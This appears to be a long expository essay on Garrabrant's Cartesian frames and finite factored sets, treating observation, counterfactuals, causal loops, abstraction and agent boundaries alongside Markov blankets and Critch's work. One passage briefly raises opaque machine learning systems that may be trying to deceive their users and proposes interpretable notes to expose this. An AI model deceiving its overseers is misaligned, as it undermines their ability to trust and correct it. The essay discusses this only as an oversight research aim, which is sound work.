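Whether observation fails depends on what the agent cares about. Someone who has seen tails could say they don't care what would have happened on heads. Their *W* would put elements 1 and 2 in the same part. The decision would then make no difference to anything in *W* if the coin lands heads, so this person does observe tails and can refuse to pay. The formal definition is the same for both people, and their disagreement about whether to pay becomes a disagreement about whether *W* should include money they would have received if the coin had landed heads.

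### Updateful and updateless observation

Garrabrant also proves that several definitions of observation in Cartesian frames are equivalent. Two of them correspond to different ways of thinking about observation, one behind refusing and the other behind paying.

The earlier, "updateful" definition splits *C*₂ into an agent certain of rain and an agent certain of sun, each of which treats the other weather as if it did not exist.

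The "updateless" definition also divides the agent in two, but each smaller agent still considers all four worlds. What it can rely on is that its own choice has no effect outside one kind of weather. Garrabrant says that an agent is "powerless outside *S*" if, whenever one of its options leads to a world outside *S* in some environment, all its other options lead to the same world in that environment. The agent that decides what to do in rain has this frame:

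| | Rain | Sun, umbrella carried | Sun, umbrella left |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry in rain | *ur* | *us* | *ns* |
| leave in rain | *nr* | *us* | *ns* |

The two rows differ only in the first column, so this agent's choice matters only when it rains. Its environment includes the decision of the other smaller agent, which determines what happens when it is sunny. As a team, the two agents have four combinations of decisions, which are the rows of *C*₂.

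If the agent can really observe the weather, the two definitions give the same result, so the agent can safely treat sunny worlds as nonexistent when it rains. The results differ when observation is only approximate. Garrabrant prefers the updateless view because it still allows for a subagent with a very small effect outside the circumstances it observes. An updateful agent has deleted those circumstances, so it cannot consider even a small effect there.

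Suppose that on heads, the predictor in the mugging works out what the agent would do only once in a thousand times, and otherwise pays nothing. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected gain of $5 and an expected loss of $50, so the agent does better by refusing, which is also what it would choose if it ignored heads. Paying becomes worthwhile only if the predictor checks more than 1% of the time.

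The formal definition of observation fails in the same way whether the predictor checks every time or once in a thousand times, because a single element in which the decision matters is enough to break orthogonality. Garrabrant suggests that an agent could assume orthogonality as a simplification. For example, someone looking at a coin that landed heads might assume that their decision has no effect on the worlds where it landed tails. This is sensible for an agent that has to work with approximations, but the agent needs probabilities and payoffs to know when the assumption is close enough, and the formalism leaves these out.

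### When a counterfactual has a definite answer

To compare options, an agent has to ask what would happen if it took each one. In a factored set, we can answer by changing some factors and keeping the others fixed. Garrabrant calls the function that does this a chimera function, because it builds a new element from pieces of two others.

In element 2 of the umbrella model, it is raining and the agent carries an umbrella only in rain. We can find what would have happened if its policy had been never to carry one by copying *A*ᵣ and *A*ₛ from an element with that policy and keeping the rain. The result is element 4, in which the agent has no umbrella in the rain. Elements 4 and 8 both have the new policy, and copying from either gives the same answer.

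Now suppose we ask what would have happened if the agent had simply left the umbrella at home. The history of the act contains all three factors, so we have to copy all three from one of the four elements in which the agent leaves the umbrella. It is raining in elements 3 and 4 and sunny in 6 and 8, so the question has no single answer.

Garrabrant calls an event "counterfactable" relative to *W*, what the agent cares about, if the event screens off its own history from *W*. Once we know the event has happened, learning how it came about tells us nothing more about *W*. "The agent leaves the umbrella" fails this test because its history includes the weather, which matters to the agent. The event would pass if the agent cared only about whether it had an umbrella.

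In transparent Newcomb, "take one box" covers elements 1, 2 and 3. The agent receives $1,000,000 in elements 1 and 2 but nothing in element 3, so asking what would happen if it took one box is ambiguous. The question is unambiguous if it specifies one of the four policies instead.

Garrabrant considers these events too vague. Asking about one is like asking what would happen if someone did either *X* or *Y*, when one could answer for *X* and *Y* separately. He suggests replacing the event with a more specific one that comes no later in the temporal order, and he shows that both causal and evidential decision theory do this.

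Suppose rain and sun are equally likely, and the agent carries the umbrella with probability 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in sun. On a rainy day, we ask what would have happened if the agent had left the umbrella at home.

- The causal method replaces the act with the policy of leaving the umbrella whatever the weather. The rain stays the same, so the agent would have got wet.
- The evidential method picks at random from the elements in which the agent leaves the umbrella, using their probabilities. The sun is shining in 90% of these cases, so the answer is that the day would probably have been sunny.

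If the agent chooses a whole policy in advance and every option is already counterfactable, the two methods lead to the same choice. They therefore differ in which specific event they assign to a vague option.

Garrabrant thinks the causal and evidential methods both give the wrong answer. In a prisoner's dilemma against someone with a similar psychology, only part of a player's reasoning is shared with the opponent. The causal method treats none of the decision as shared, while the evidential method treats all of it that way. He thinks the right replacement lies between these extremes and depends on how the player reaches the decision. This states the problem more exactly than the usual dispute does, but he gives no procedure for finding the replacement.

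A reader objected that counterfactable events might be too rare to be useful. Almost everything that happened on Earth before last night could have affected last night's weather, so a counterfactable event might have to specify nearly the whole state of the world. Garrabrant replied that an agent can often take past events as given. Two prisoners, for instance, can start from everything that happened before they entered their cells, which makes the histories much smaller. One can also use a simpler model of the world, or accept events that only approximately screen off their histories.

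He applies the same test to machine learning systems whose workings nobody understands. The output of such a system may leave out facts in its history that people care about, such as whether the system is trying to deceive them. He would like the system to add notes until the output and notes together screen off that history. The same reader pointed out that a complete record of the computation would meet this requirement but be of little use to someone who could not interpret it. Garrabrant agreed that people's understanding of the output, not just the output, has to screen off the history.

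### Untangling causal loops

Predictions also create apparent loops in time. In the AXRP interview, Filan gave the example of a Go player who imagines what will follow from a move and then plays it. If the player's expectation is a simplified version of what actually happens, one might draw an arrow from what happens to the expectation. The expectation also affects the move, and the move affects what happens, so the arrows form a loop, which Pearl's causal graphs do not allow.

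In the MIRI post *Saving Time*, Garrabrant considers allowing several orders of time. In the agent's order, the choice in Newcomb's problem could come before the predictor fills the boxes, and in the order of physics it could come after. He thinks this is right but doubts that it removes every loop.

In his harder example, two copies of a program called FairBot play a prisoner's dilemma. Each can read the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem, implies that both find the proof and cooperate. Each program's cooperation seems to cause the other's, and we have no reason to put either one first.

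Garrabrant hopes to remove such loops by separating an event from a less detailed version of it. In an ordinary decision, the agent's model of the outcome comes first, then the choice, and then the outcome itself. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the choice comes before the boxes are filled. For the FairBots, an abstract proof of cooperation comes before the detailed execution of either program.

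In one version of Newcomb's problem, a person takes either one box or both, and reaches out with either the left or the right hand. The number of boxes and the hand used are the two factors of a set with four elements. What the predictor puts in the large box depends only on the number of boxes, so its history contains only the first factor. The history of the person's exact movement contains both factors. The filling of the box is therefore strictly before the movement, but not strictly before the choice of how many boxes to take. "The choice" seems to come both before and after the filling because the phrase can refer to either the number of boxes or the exact movement.

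In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the contents of the box and the number of boxes taken are the same partition. This fits Garrabrant's view of the ordinary problem. He told AXRP that he sees one variable, at a single point in "logical time", that affects both how the box is filled and what the person chooses. He thinks abstraction matters more when people can see predictions of themselves. They can then do the opposite of what they see. They also cannot simulate every step of their own thinking, because the simulation would be part of that thinking, so any prediction they examine has to leave out some detail.

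Pearl's graphs are poorly suited to this solution. The detailed movement determines the number of boxes taken, so we would normally draw an arrow from the detailed variable to the coarse one, which is the wrong direction for Garrabrant's purpose. If we put the coarse variable first instead, we could still add a second copy of it after the detailed variable, and we couldn't tell from the graph which copy should come first. Factored sets avoid both problems because a coarse variable is never later than the detailed one, and two variables that always carry the same information are the same partition.

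Filan objected that people's expectations are sometimes wrong, so they are not simply coarser versions of what happens. Garrabrant agreed, but said that exact relationships can still hold within a high-level model. Errors also don't necessarily bring the loop back. Suppose the umbrella carrier relies on a forecast that depends on the weather and on a separate factor for error. The weather is strictly before the forecast, so the forecast is not a coarser version of the weather. But the forecast is still strictly before the decision about the umbrella, and the decision is no later than the final result.

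A more serious limit is that someone has to find the coarse variable first. In the example with two hands, the number of boxes is a factor, so the model does not represent how the person chose it. *Saving Time* proposes an order for the FairBots but does not construct a factored set for them. The existence of a proof is a mathematical fact, so it cannot vary between possible worlds. To treat it as a variable with more than one value, we would need elements in which the proof does not exist, even though Löb's theorem guarantees that it does.

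*Factored space models* (2024) continues in this direction by developing a version of orthogonality that applies between different levels of description. It speculates that this could help with systems that reason about themselves, including language models, and with agents whose actions depend on their models of the consequences.

### Four equally likely cases

Garrabrant would need a notion of logical causality to say that one mathematical fact comes before another in time. He had hoped to derive this notion from logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Pearl's methods do not suit this purpose because so many mathematical statements follow from others. Factored sets can handle such relationships, but they fail on a very simple distribution.

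Let *X* be the parity (odd or even) of a digit of π that nobody has computed, *Y* the parity of another such digit, and *Z* whether the two parities match. A reasoner with no further information gives each of the four combinations of *X* and *Y* a probability of ¼.

Any two of these questions are then independent. For example, the probability that the first digit is even and the two digits match is ¼, which is ½ × ½. But *Y* and *Z* together determine *X*, because the second digit's answer and whether the digits match are enough to work out the first digit's answer.

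If we treat every independence as orthogonality, the history of *X* shares no factor with the history of *Y* or the history of *Z*. But *Y* and *Z* together determine *X*, so every factor in the history of *X* must belong to one of those two histories. The history of *X* must therefore be empty, which would make *X* certain. Since its probability is ½, no factored set can account for all three independences.

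We could give up some of them by taking two of the questions as factors and deriving the third. There are three ways to do this, and all three fit the probabilities equally well, even though a person would say that the two digits are basic and the match between them is derived.

Uneven probabilities would remove the ambiguity, as they did when it rained on 30% of days, but Garrabrant expects logical induction to produce, many times, a distribution that is at least approximately uniform.

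## How do they handle descriptions at different levels of detail?

Garrabrant's method for resolving causal loops requires a variable and a less detailed version of it to be in the same model, and factored sets allow this. In Cartesian frames, each level of detail has its own set of worlds and its own frame, and a function connects one level to the other.

### From detailed worlds to coarse ones

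Let *W* be a detailed set of worlds and *V* a coarser one. A function *p* sends each world in *W* to the world in *V* that describes the same situation in less detail. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, *W* distinguishes Amy eating a sandwich in red socks from Amy eating one in yellow socks, while *V* has only one world in which she eats a sandwich. Then *p* sends both detailed worlds to that one.

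A frame *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·) over *W* becomes a frame over *V* if we apply *p* to every cell. The new frame is (*A*, *E*, ⋆), where

*a* ⋆ *e* = *p*(*a* · *e*).

The agent and the environment keep all their options, but some rows or columns may become identical, and we can then delete the duplicates. In another example, a person can ask for chocolate or not. The matrix has four columns because the fruit on offer may be an apple or an orange, and chocolate may or may not be available. If the person likes both fruits equally and the coarse worlds record only enjoyment, the kind of fruit no longer matters and two columns are enough.

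*Functors and Coarse Worlds*, a post in Garrabrant's original sequence, shows that an agent controls a property of the coarse worlds exactly when it controls the set of all detailed worlds that *p* sends into that property. This is because a row of the coarse matrix lies inside the property exactly when the same row of the detailed matrix lies inside that set.

Observation carries over only from the detailed frame to the coarse one. To observe something, an agent needs options that produce exactly the same worlds as other options do, and dropping a detail can turn two different worlds into the same world.

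### Checking the sky

In the post's example, an AI system has to say whether a number is prime. It can calculate the answer, which heats the machine, or answer without thinking. The system can observe whether the number is prime if the worlds include only the number's primality and the answer, but not if they also include the heat.

The umbrella carrier is in the same position if the worlds record whether it checked the sky. Write + for a world in which it checked and − for one in which it did not:

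| | *r* | *s* |
|---|---|---|
| carry without checking | *ur*− | *us*− |
| leave without checking | *nr*− | *ns*− |
| check, then carry anyway | *ur*+ | *us*+ |
| check, then leave anyway | *nr*+ | *ns*+ |
| check, carry only in rain | *ur*+ | *ns*+ |
| check, carry only in sun | *nr*+ | *us*+ |

If we erase the signs and delete the duplicate rows, we get *C*₂, whose agent observes the weather. The agent in the detailed frame does not observe the weather. To do so, it would need the row (*ur*−, *ns*−), which matches the first row in rain and the second row in sun. That row does not exist because the agent cannot respond to the weather without checking the sky.

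Garrabrant accepts that what an agent observes depends on the level of description. Under a complete physical description, the umbrella carrier could not observe anything informative, and here adding a single detail is enough to stop it from observing the weather.

The detailed frame still contains something like ordinary observation. If the agent gives up the two options that skip the check, the four remaining rows include every combination, and it observes the weather. We can also externalize the decision to check, as we externalized White's first move in chess. The remaining agent can then observe "the agent checked and it is raining". So the agent in the full table can't observe the weather because it could still decide not to look. This seems reasonable to me, since such an agent has to act to get the information, and the coarse frame leaves out that step.

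Going from coarse worlds to detailed ones is harder, because we can fill in the missing detail in many ways. Garrabrant lets the environment choose among them. In *C*₂, the environment then decides whether the agent checks the sky, so the agent no longer controls this, but it observes the weather. Refining a frame this way and then coarsening it gives back the original, apart from duplicates, but coarsening and then refining does not.

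The factored-set definition of observation also depends on the level of description, but it makes this explicit by referring to what the agent cares about. Suppose that in the eight-element model the agent checks the sky exactly when its policy depends on the weather (elements 2, 3, 6 and 7). If it cares only about the umbrella and the weather, it observes the weather. If it also cares about whether it checked, it does not observe the weather, because what it would do in rain then affects something it cares about even when the sun is shining.

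The order in time stays the same. "Did the agent check?" is one more partition of the same eight elements, so we don't need a second model to include it. Its history is {*A*ᵣ, *A*ₛ}, so checking comes strictly before the act, as the weather does.

### Variables as information

Every partition of a factored set's elements counts as a variable, so the modeller does not have to add variables. The four umbrella worlds have 15 partitions, and the eight-element model has 4,140. Garrabrant told AXRP that his deepest disagreement with Pearl is about the status of variables. He holds that there is "nothing real about the variables beyond their information content".

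Suppose *X* is the temperature in Celsius, *X*′ is the same temperature in Fahrenheit, and *Y* is whether someone wears a coat. In a causal graph, we have to choose between a graph with an arrow from *X* to *Y* and one with an arrow from *X*′ to *Y*. In a factored set, *X* and *X*′ are the same partition, so it makes no sense to ask which of them *Y* responds to.

This is less convincing if the copies are two thermometers on a wall, because the person may look at only one, and we could find out which by breaking one of them. But then the two readings can differ, so a model that includes broken thermometers has separate partitions for them. The two readings are one variable only in a model where they always agree, and we can't use such a model to ask what would happen if only one thermometer failed.

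Size is another drawback. Ten yes-or-no variables fit easily into a diagram, but they have 1,024 combinations of values, and a set of 1,024 elements has an enormous number of partitions. Garrabrant suggests that this is partly why his theory has so few pictures.

### Why functions cause trouble in causal graphs

Pearl's method uses a rule called d-separation to read conditional independences off a graph. To infer a graph from data, one usually assumes that the graph implies exactly the independences in the data. *Factored space models* shows that when some variables are functions of others, there is generally no such graph. Its example is a list of numbers, their mean, and a later variable that depends on the mean and some noise.

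The cloudy mornings can illustrate the same problem. Let *X* be the percentage of the sky that clouds cover, to the nearest whole number, and let *Y* be whether the morning counts as cloudy, which means that *X* is at least 50. Let *Z* be whether the agent takes the umbrella, which it decides by the same coin toss as before. Then:

- Given *Y*, the exact percentage reveals nothing more about *Z*, because the agent responds only to whether the morning is cloudy.
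- Given *X*, learning *Y* reveals nothing more about *Z*, because *X* already determines *Y*.
- *Z* still depends on the clouds.

The graph *X* → *Y* → *Z* implies the first independence but not the second. A graph with arrows from *X* to both *Y* and *Z* implies the second but not the first. No graph can imply only these two, because d-separation obeys a rule called intersection. If a graph implies that *Z* is independent of *X* given *Y*, and of *Y* given *X*, it also implies that *Z* is independent of *X* and *Y* together. A graph that implied both would therefore make the umbrella independent of the clouds.

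Probabilities are guaranteed to obey this rule only if every combination of values is possible. A function always makes some combinations impossible, such as 10% cover on a cloudy morning. An extension of the rule, D-separation (with a capital D), allows for variables that are functions of their direct causes, but it does not cover this case either.

In a factored set, we can take the exact cover and the coin as factors. *X* and *Z* are then orthogonal given *Y*, for the same reason that rain and the umbrella were. Knowing *X* fixes *Y*, which then has an empty history, so *Y* and *Z* are orthogonal given *X*. Unconditionally, the histories of all three variables include the cover, so *Z* is not orthogonal to *X* or *Y*. All three facts therefore hold in one model.

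*Factored space models* also shows how to turn any causal graph into a factored set. For each variable, the set has one factor per combination of values of that variable's direct causes. A graph with a single arrow from the weather to the umbrella gives the three factors of the eight-element model. For the variables in the original graph, orthogonality agrees with d-separation, and "strictly before" agrees with being upstream along the arrows. Switching to the factored set therefore preserves the graph's independences and lets us include functions of its variables.

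One can also keep causal graphs and use a separate one for each level. Beckers and Halpern, in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), define several relations between a detailed causal model and a simpler one. They hope this will help when the only available model of a system is too complicated for people to understand. Their definitions require the levels to match exactly. They expect most real matches to be approximate, but leave that case to later work. *Factored space models* argues that this approach needs separate models because one graph cannot hold variables from both levels. Separate models are enough for someone who works at one level at a time, but they are less suitable for an agent whose simplified prediction of its own action helps cause that action, because the prediction and the action then belong to the same chain of events.

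### Grue and bleen

If every partition is a variable, strange partitions have the same status as familiar ones. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. It is "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. The words come from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction, though he defined them differently.

We can describe the symbol completely by its number and its colour, or by its number and whether it is grue. The second description sounds artificial only because we defined grue in terms of blue and green. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen could define "blue" as "bleen if it is a 0 and grue if it is a 1", and would find our colours just as artificial.

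Probabilities can break this symmetry. Suppose the symbol is 0 with probability 0.8 and, independently, blue with probability 0.6:

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 (bleen) | 0.32 (grue) |
| 1 | 0.12 (grue) | 0.08 (bleen) |

The chance that a 0 is grue is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, and the chance that a 1 is grue is 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6. Number and grueness are therefore dependent, while number and colour are independent. Someone who starts with number and grueness can combine them to get colour, and notice that colour is independent of number. If this independence reflects orthogonality, the earlier argument about the weather and the umbrella applies, and number and colour are both strictly before grueness. Colour is then basic and grueness derived, regardless of which variables we used to describe the situation at first.

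Garrabrant claims only that this captures part of what makes a concept good. One limitation is that it depends on the probabilities. If blue and green are equally likely, number is independent of grueness as well as of colour, so we have no statistical reason to prefer colour to grueness.

A derived variable can also be a good concept. In the forecast example, whether the agent had an umbrella was derived from the weather and from whether the choice suited the weather, just as grueness is derived from number and colour. But "umbrella" is more familiar and useful than "suits the weather".

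The method does not solve Goodman's puzzle either. In his version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so we cannot use past data to choose between "green" and "grue" in predictions. In Garrabrant's version, we have already seen symbols of all four kinds.

In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant suggested that individual neurons in a neural network might be like grue, derived from other variables that would describe the computation better. Researchers already look for meaningful combinations of neurons, but Filan said the methods he knew of seemed to rest on good results and lists of concepts people had chosen in advance, more than on a theory. He added that finding good concepts is a different problem from finding the ones a system uses. Garrabrant did not expect to apply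 his mathematics directly to networks, but saw it as a proof of concept that one can distinguish blue from grue using raw data.

### When a coarser description is good enough

Garrabrant proposes a test for whether a simple variable *Y* is a good abstraction of a complicated variable *X*. *W* now stands for everything the agent cares about. *Y* passes if it screens off *X* from *W*, that is, if *X* is orthogonal to *W* given *Y*. The agent can then think in terms of *Y* without missing anything important. Garrabrant also considers a weaker version in which *W* contains only what the agent cares about in a particular context. He describes the idea as a whole as vague and rough.

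On the cloudy mornings, "cloudy or clear" is a good abstraction of the exact cloud cover for someone who cares only about whether the agent takes an umbrella, but a poor one for a photographer who cares about the light. The four worlds of *C*₂ are a good abstraction of the worlds that record whether the agent checked the sky, provided the agent does not mind the effort of checking. Savage's consequence "win an umbrella" is not a good abstraction, because the value of the umbrella depends on the weather.

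The test also shows why functions cause serious problems for causal graphs. If *Y* is a function of *X*, then *Y* is independent of *W* given *X*. If *Y* is also a good abstraction of *X*, then *X* is independent of *W* given *Y*. As in the cloud example, a graph can imply both of these independences only if it also makes *W* independent of both *X* and *Y*. So whenever *X* matters to the agent and *Y* is a good abstraction of it, no causal graph that includes all three variables implies exactly the right independences.

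The main theorem of the preprint *Factored space models* restates Garrabrant's fundamental theorem with a new proof, so this test has a definite statistical meaning even when *Y* is a function of *X*. The paper adds that checking any small region of the distributions that respect the factors is enough. An independence that holds under every slight change in the factors' probabilities is therefore structural and not a coincidence. However, the paper does not prove that a variable passing the test is a good abstraction.

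The test does not determine which abstraction an agent should use. *X* itself always passes, since a variable screens itself off, so we need some further reason to prefer a simpler *Y*. Someone also has to specify *W*. Because orthogonality is exact, *Y* fails if *X* has even a tiny remaining effect on something the agent cares about, so most useful simplifications would probably fail.

Many quantities that people simplify, such as temperature, are continuous, and the finite theory covers them only after rounding. Matthias Mayer, a co-author of the preprint, extends part of the theory to infinite sets in *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*. The extension covers only orthogonality without conditions, so it does not cover screening off, which requires a condition. Mayer also proves in that post that a computer can always decide which temporal relations follow from a given list of orthogonality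 facts, a question Garrabrant had left open. Other posts by Mayer cover histories and the fundamental theorem for infinite spaces, and one of them presents a counterexample.

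## How do they compare with Markov blankets as accounts of an agent's boundary?

Garrabrant uses screening off to test whether a simple description leaves out anything important. Other researchers use the same relation to say where an agent ends. A Markov blanket is a layer of variables that screens off everything inside a system from everything outside it, so the inside and the outside carry information about each other only through that layer.

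### Pearl's definition

Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for working with Bayesian networks, which are causal graphs that also give the probability of each variable's values given the values of its direct causes. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables whose values, once known, make it independent of all the rest. *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (Clark, 2017) traces the name to the mathematician Andrey Markov.

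The blanket of a variable *X* consists of its direct causes, or parents, its direct effects, or children, and the other direct causes of those effects, or co-parents:

mb(*X*) = pa(*X*) ∪ ch(*X*) ∪ copa(*X*).

Suppose an agent looks out of the window, forms an intention and tries to put up its umbrella. The weather affects both the view and the wind. The view affects the intention, and the intention and the wind together determine whether the umbrella opens. The weather and the umbrella determine whether the agent gets wet.

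The blanket of the intention contains the view, the umbrella and the wind. The wind belongs there because an umbrella could be closed either because the agent decided against opening it or because the wind blew it shut. If we learn that the air was still, we can conclude that the agent decided against it. Once we know all three variables, we learn nothing more about the intention from the weather or the agent's wet clothes.

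To estimate one variable in a network of thousands, a statistician only needs to look at the handful of variables in its Markov blanket.

### Friston's living blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a much larger role. According to his free-energy principle, living things survive by minimizing a quantity called free energy, an upper limit on how surprising their sensory input is under their model of the world. They can lower it by improving the model, or by acting so that the input matches what they expect.

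In 2013 Friston simulated a "primordial soup" to show how an organism's boundary might form. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, describes the procedure. Particles move through a viscous fluid, affect their neighbours through Newtonian and electrochemical forces, and settle into a blob. A third of them exert no electrochemical force on the others. Friston then graphed which particles affected which electrochemically at the end of the run. He labelled the eight most densely connected particles "internal" and found their Markov blanket by tracing their parents, their children and their children's other parents.

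Friston called the parents "sensory states", the rest of the blanket "active states", and everything else external. In the simulated fluid, the blanket particles surrounded the internal ones much as a membrane surrounds a cell. In his general scheme, internal states do not directly affect sensory states, and external states do not directly affect active states. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) consider this literature's characterization of sensory and active variables an interesting contribution.

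Friston and others have since used blankets to argue about where minds and organisms end. Some treat any system with a blanket as at least a rudimentary agent. Researchers have also applied the free-energy principle to the Earth's climate in support of the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the planet as something like an organism.

### The map and the territory

Bruineberg and colleagues object that a Markov blanket, unlike a membrane, is a feature of a model rather than of the world. They call the original statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket", and argue that the tool's success is no evidence that the boundary exists.

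The blanket in the simulation depends heavily on the modeller's choices. Friston built his graph from the electrochemical forces and left out the Newtonian ones without explaining why. He also needed a set of internal particles before he could look for a blanket. Every variable in a Bayesian network has a blanket, and choosing a different variable as the inside gives a different blanket, so the mathematics doesn't determine which variable is the agent.

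Co-parents are also hard to classify as sensory or active states. In the umbrella example, the wind is in the blanket of the agent's intention, though it is neither one of the agent's senses nor one of its actions. The procedure in the simulation classifies the wind as an active state because it is a co-parent. But Friston also defines sensory states as the members of the blanket that external states directly affect, and the wind fits that definition because the weather affects it. Bruineberg and colleagues find that other papers on the free-energy principle ignore co-parents altogether.

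"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" concludes that Friston's followers face a dilemma. They can keep Pearl's definition, which does not determine where organisms end, or they can add premises about what the world is like, in which case their philosophical conclusions depend mostly on those premises.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 35 commentaries on the paper. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about reality from a blanket that is only a modelling tool, but think a sharp division between two kinds of blanket overlooks the value of a continuum between them. Clark takes such a position by treating the discovery of a blanket as a sign that some real boundary produces the independence. One can hold this view without identifying the blanket with the boundary,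 because a sign can be good or bad evidence.

Another commentator argued that we should not expect a general theory of agents to give a single boundary. Garrabrant would presumably agree, since he allows many frames on the same worlds. He also avoids the charge of confusing map and territory, because he says openly that people impose the division between agent and environment. But in doing so he claims less than Friston, who at least tried to start from moving particles and end with an organism. A Cartesian frame starts with the agent's options already listed.

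### Critch's directed boundary

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch developed a version of the Markov blanket that separates influence going in from influence going out. He wants it to apply to cells, people, families and nations, partly to define what it would mean for an AI system to respect a person's boundary.

He represents the world as a series of complete states, each of which depends only on the one before. At each time *t*, he divides the state into four parts:

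- the viscera *V*ₜ, which are the inside of the living system;
- the active boundary *A*ₜ, which the viscera mainly control;
- the passive boundary *P*ₜ, which the environment mainly controls;
- the environment *E*ₜ.

The letter *A* here stands for only one part of the agent, whereas in a Cartesian frame it stands for all the agent's options.

In a perfect boundary, the environment affects the viscera and the active boundary only by way of the passive boundary, and the viscera affect the environment and the passive boundary only by way of the active boundary. Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures how far they fall short:

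Infil(*φ*) = Aggₜ Mut((*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁); *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ)

Exfil(*φ*) = Aggₜ Mut((*P*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁); *V*ₜ | *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *E*ₜ)

Mut(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) is conditional mutual information, the average number of bits we learn about *X* from *Y* when we already know *Z*. Agg combines the values for all the time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. *φ* is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world.

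Infiltration is therefore the information the environment provides about the system's next state beyond what the system's present state already provides. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely and the blinds are down, so that nothing at the agent's boundary indicates the weather. Damp air affects the agent's mood directly, so its decision about the umbrella suits the weather nine times in ten, in rain and sun alike. The infiltration in that step is about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. If the damp instead makes the agent's knee ache, and the agent decides by the ache alone, we can include the knee in the passive boundary. Infiltration then falls to zero, and the damp's influence counts as perception.

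Exfiltration is the reverse. A scanner that read the agent's intention directly from its brain would cause exfiltration, while a neighbour who saw the agent pick up the umbrella would learn about the intention through the active boundary.

Critch also requires the system to make decisions that keep it going as a decision-maker. He represents these decisions by a rule *r* that takes the present viscera and boundary and gives probabilities for the next viscera and active boundary. The rule does not use the environment as an input, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Unlike Friston, he does not assume that the system minimizes surprise or any other quantity. He thinks many organisms settle for what is good enough.

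He describes the result as much like a Cartesian frame extended over time, with the agent divided into boundary and viscera. If nothing leaks and nothing is random, we can turn it into a frame with decision rules as rows, matching "situation rules" as columns and histories as worlds. The decision rule then determines the system's next viscera and active boundary, and the situation rule determines the next passive boundary and environment, so the two rules together produce one history from a given starting state. If the environment leaks into the viscera, a decision rule no longer determines what the system does next, and we can't fill in the matrix from the two rules alone.

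This frame resembles the one for AIXI, with the two parts of the boundary replacing Hutter's tapes, so it brings back the fixed inputs and outputs that Garrabrant wanted to derive. Critch can at least measure how well a proposed set of inputs and outputs fits, which is not possible in Hutter's model.

Garrabrant liked Critch's work but doubted that a boundary divides neatly into an active and a passive part, because some features, such as an umbrella the agent holds up in a strong wind, seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Critch suggested using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to decide which side controls each feature more. Garrabrant granted that this would give a definite answer, but he was not convinced that the resulting categories would be natural.

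### Dividing objects and dividing possibilities

In *Boundaries vs Frames*, partly a response to Critch, Garrabrant imagines a world made of basic objects, such as atoms, each of which can be in several states. *R* is the set of objects, and *S* is the set of all ways to assign a state to each object, so *S* is the product of the objects' sets of states.

A boundary in his sense divides the atoms of *R* into those inside the agent, *a*, and those outside, *e*. Every atom belongs to exactly one of these sets, so *R* = *a* ⊔ *e*.

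A frame divides *S*. Let *A* be the set of all combined states of the atoms in *a*, and *E* the set of all combined states of the atoms in *e*. Any state of the agent can go with any state of the environment, so *S* = *A* × *E*. With a frame, we find the environment by ignoring all differences in the agent's state, rather than by removing the agent's atoms from the list as we do with a boundary.

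Every boundary therefore yields a frame. If the world has three atoms with two states each, and two of them belong to the agent, then the agent has four states, the environment has two and the world has 4 × 2 = 8.

The umbrella example shows why the reverse fails. Suppose the world contains two objects, an umbrella that is either up or down and a sky that is either rainy or sunny. Only two boundaries put something on each side, because the agent must be either the umbrella or the sky. But the four possible worlds have six two-by-two frames. *C*₁ and its dual come from the two boundaries. The other four all use whether the umbrella suits the weather, which depends on both objects, so dividing the objects between agent and environment can't produce these frames.

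Garrabrant prefers frames to Markov blankets partly because someone who starts with a list of objects has already done half the work of finding boundaries. He admits this argument is weaker than it sounds, since dividing the world into atoms is a different task from drawing a line around some of them. His main reason is that he expects "informational organisms" such as memes and algorithms, which have no such list of objects, to become more powerful relative to physical ones.

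Critch replied that he never meant to restrict boundaries to physical objects. A social boundary between two groups is hard to describe in terms of particles, but he thinks it is often a Markov blanket in some more abstract space. He proposed using "part" for a piece of *R* and "factor" for a piece of *S*, and keeping "boundary" for both cases. Garrabrant agreed completely. Their remaining differences concern the mathematics more than the things they want to describe.

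### Thick boundaries

The boundary between *a* and *e* is a line with nothing in it. To describe a skin or a membrane, Garrabrant lets the inside and the outside overlap and calls the overlap a thick boundary. In the corresponding "thick frame", the agent's state and the environment's state both include the state of the overlap, and they must match on that part.

Suppose the overlap is the view through the window, which is either grey or bright. The inside consists of the view and the agent's intention, and the outside consists of the view and the weather. If the intention and the weather also have two values each, each side has four states. If the glass is dirty enough for the view to be misleading, any intention and any weather can go with either view. The whole world then has eight states, four with each view, while two independent sides would have 4 × 4 = 16. In general, *S* is the sum,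 over all states *b* of the overlap, of the product of the set of agent states that agree with *b* and the set of environment states that agree with *b*.

Once we know the view, the inside and the outside vary freely, which is a Markov blanket without the probabilities. Garrabrant describes them as orthogonal given the thick frame, though he says he is using the term loosely. If we take the term strictly, his theorem connecting orthogonality with independence applies, so the view is a Markov blanket in every probability distribution that respects the factors.

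He also interprets the two sides of a boundary in a way that matches Critch's two leaks. Keeping information about the inside from getting out protects the agent's privacy, and keeping the outside from controlling the inside protects its free will.

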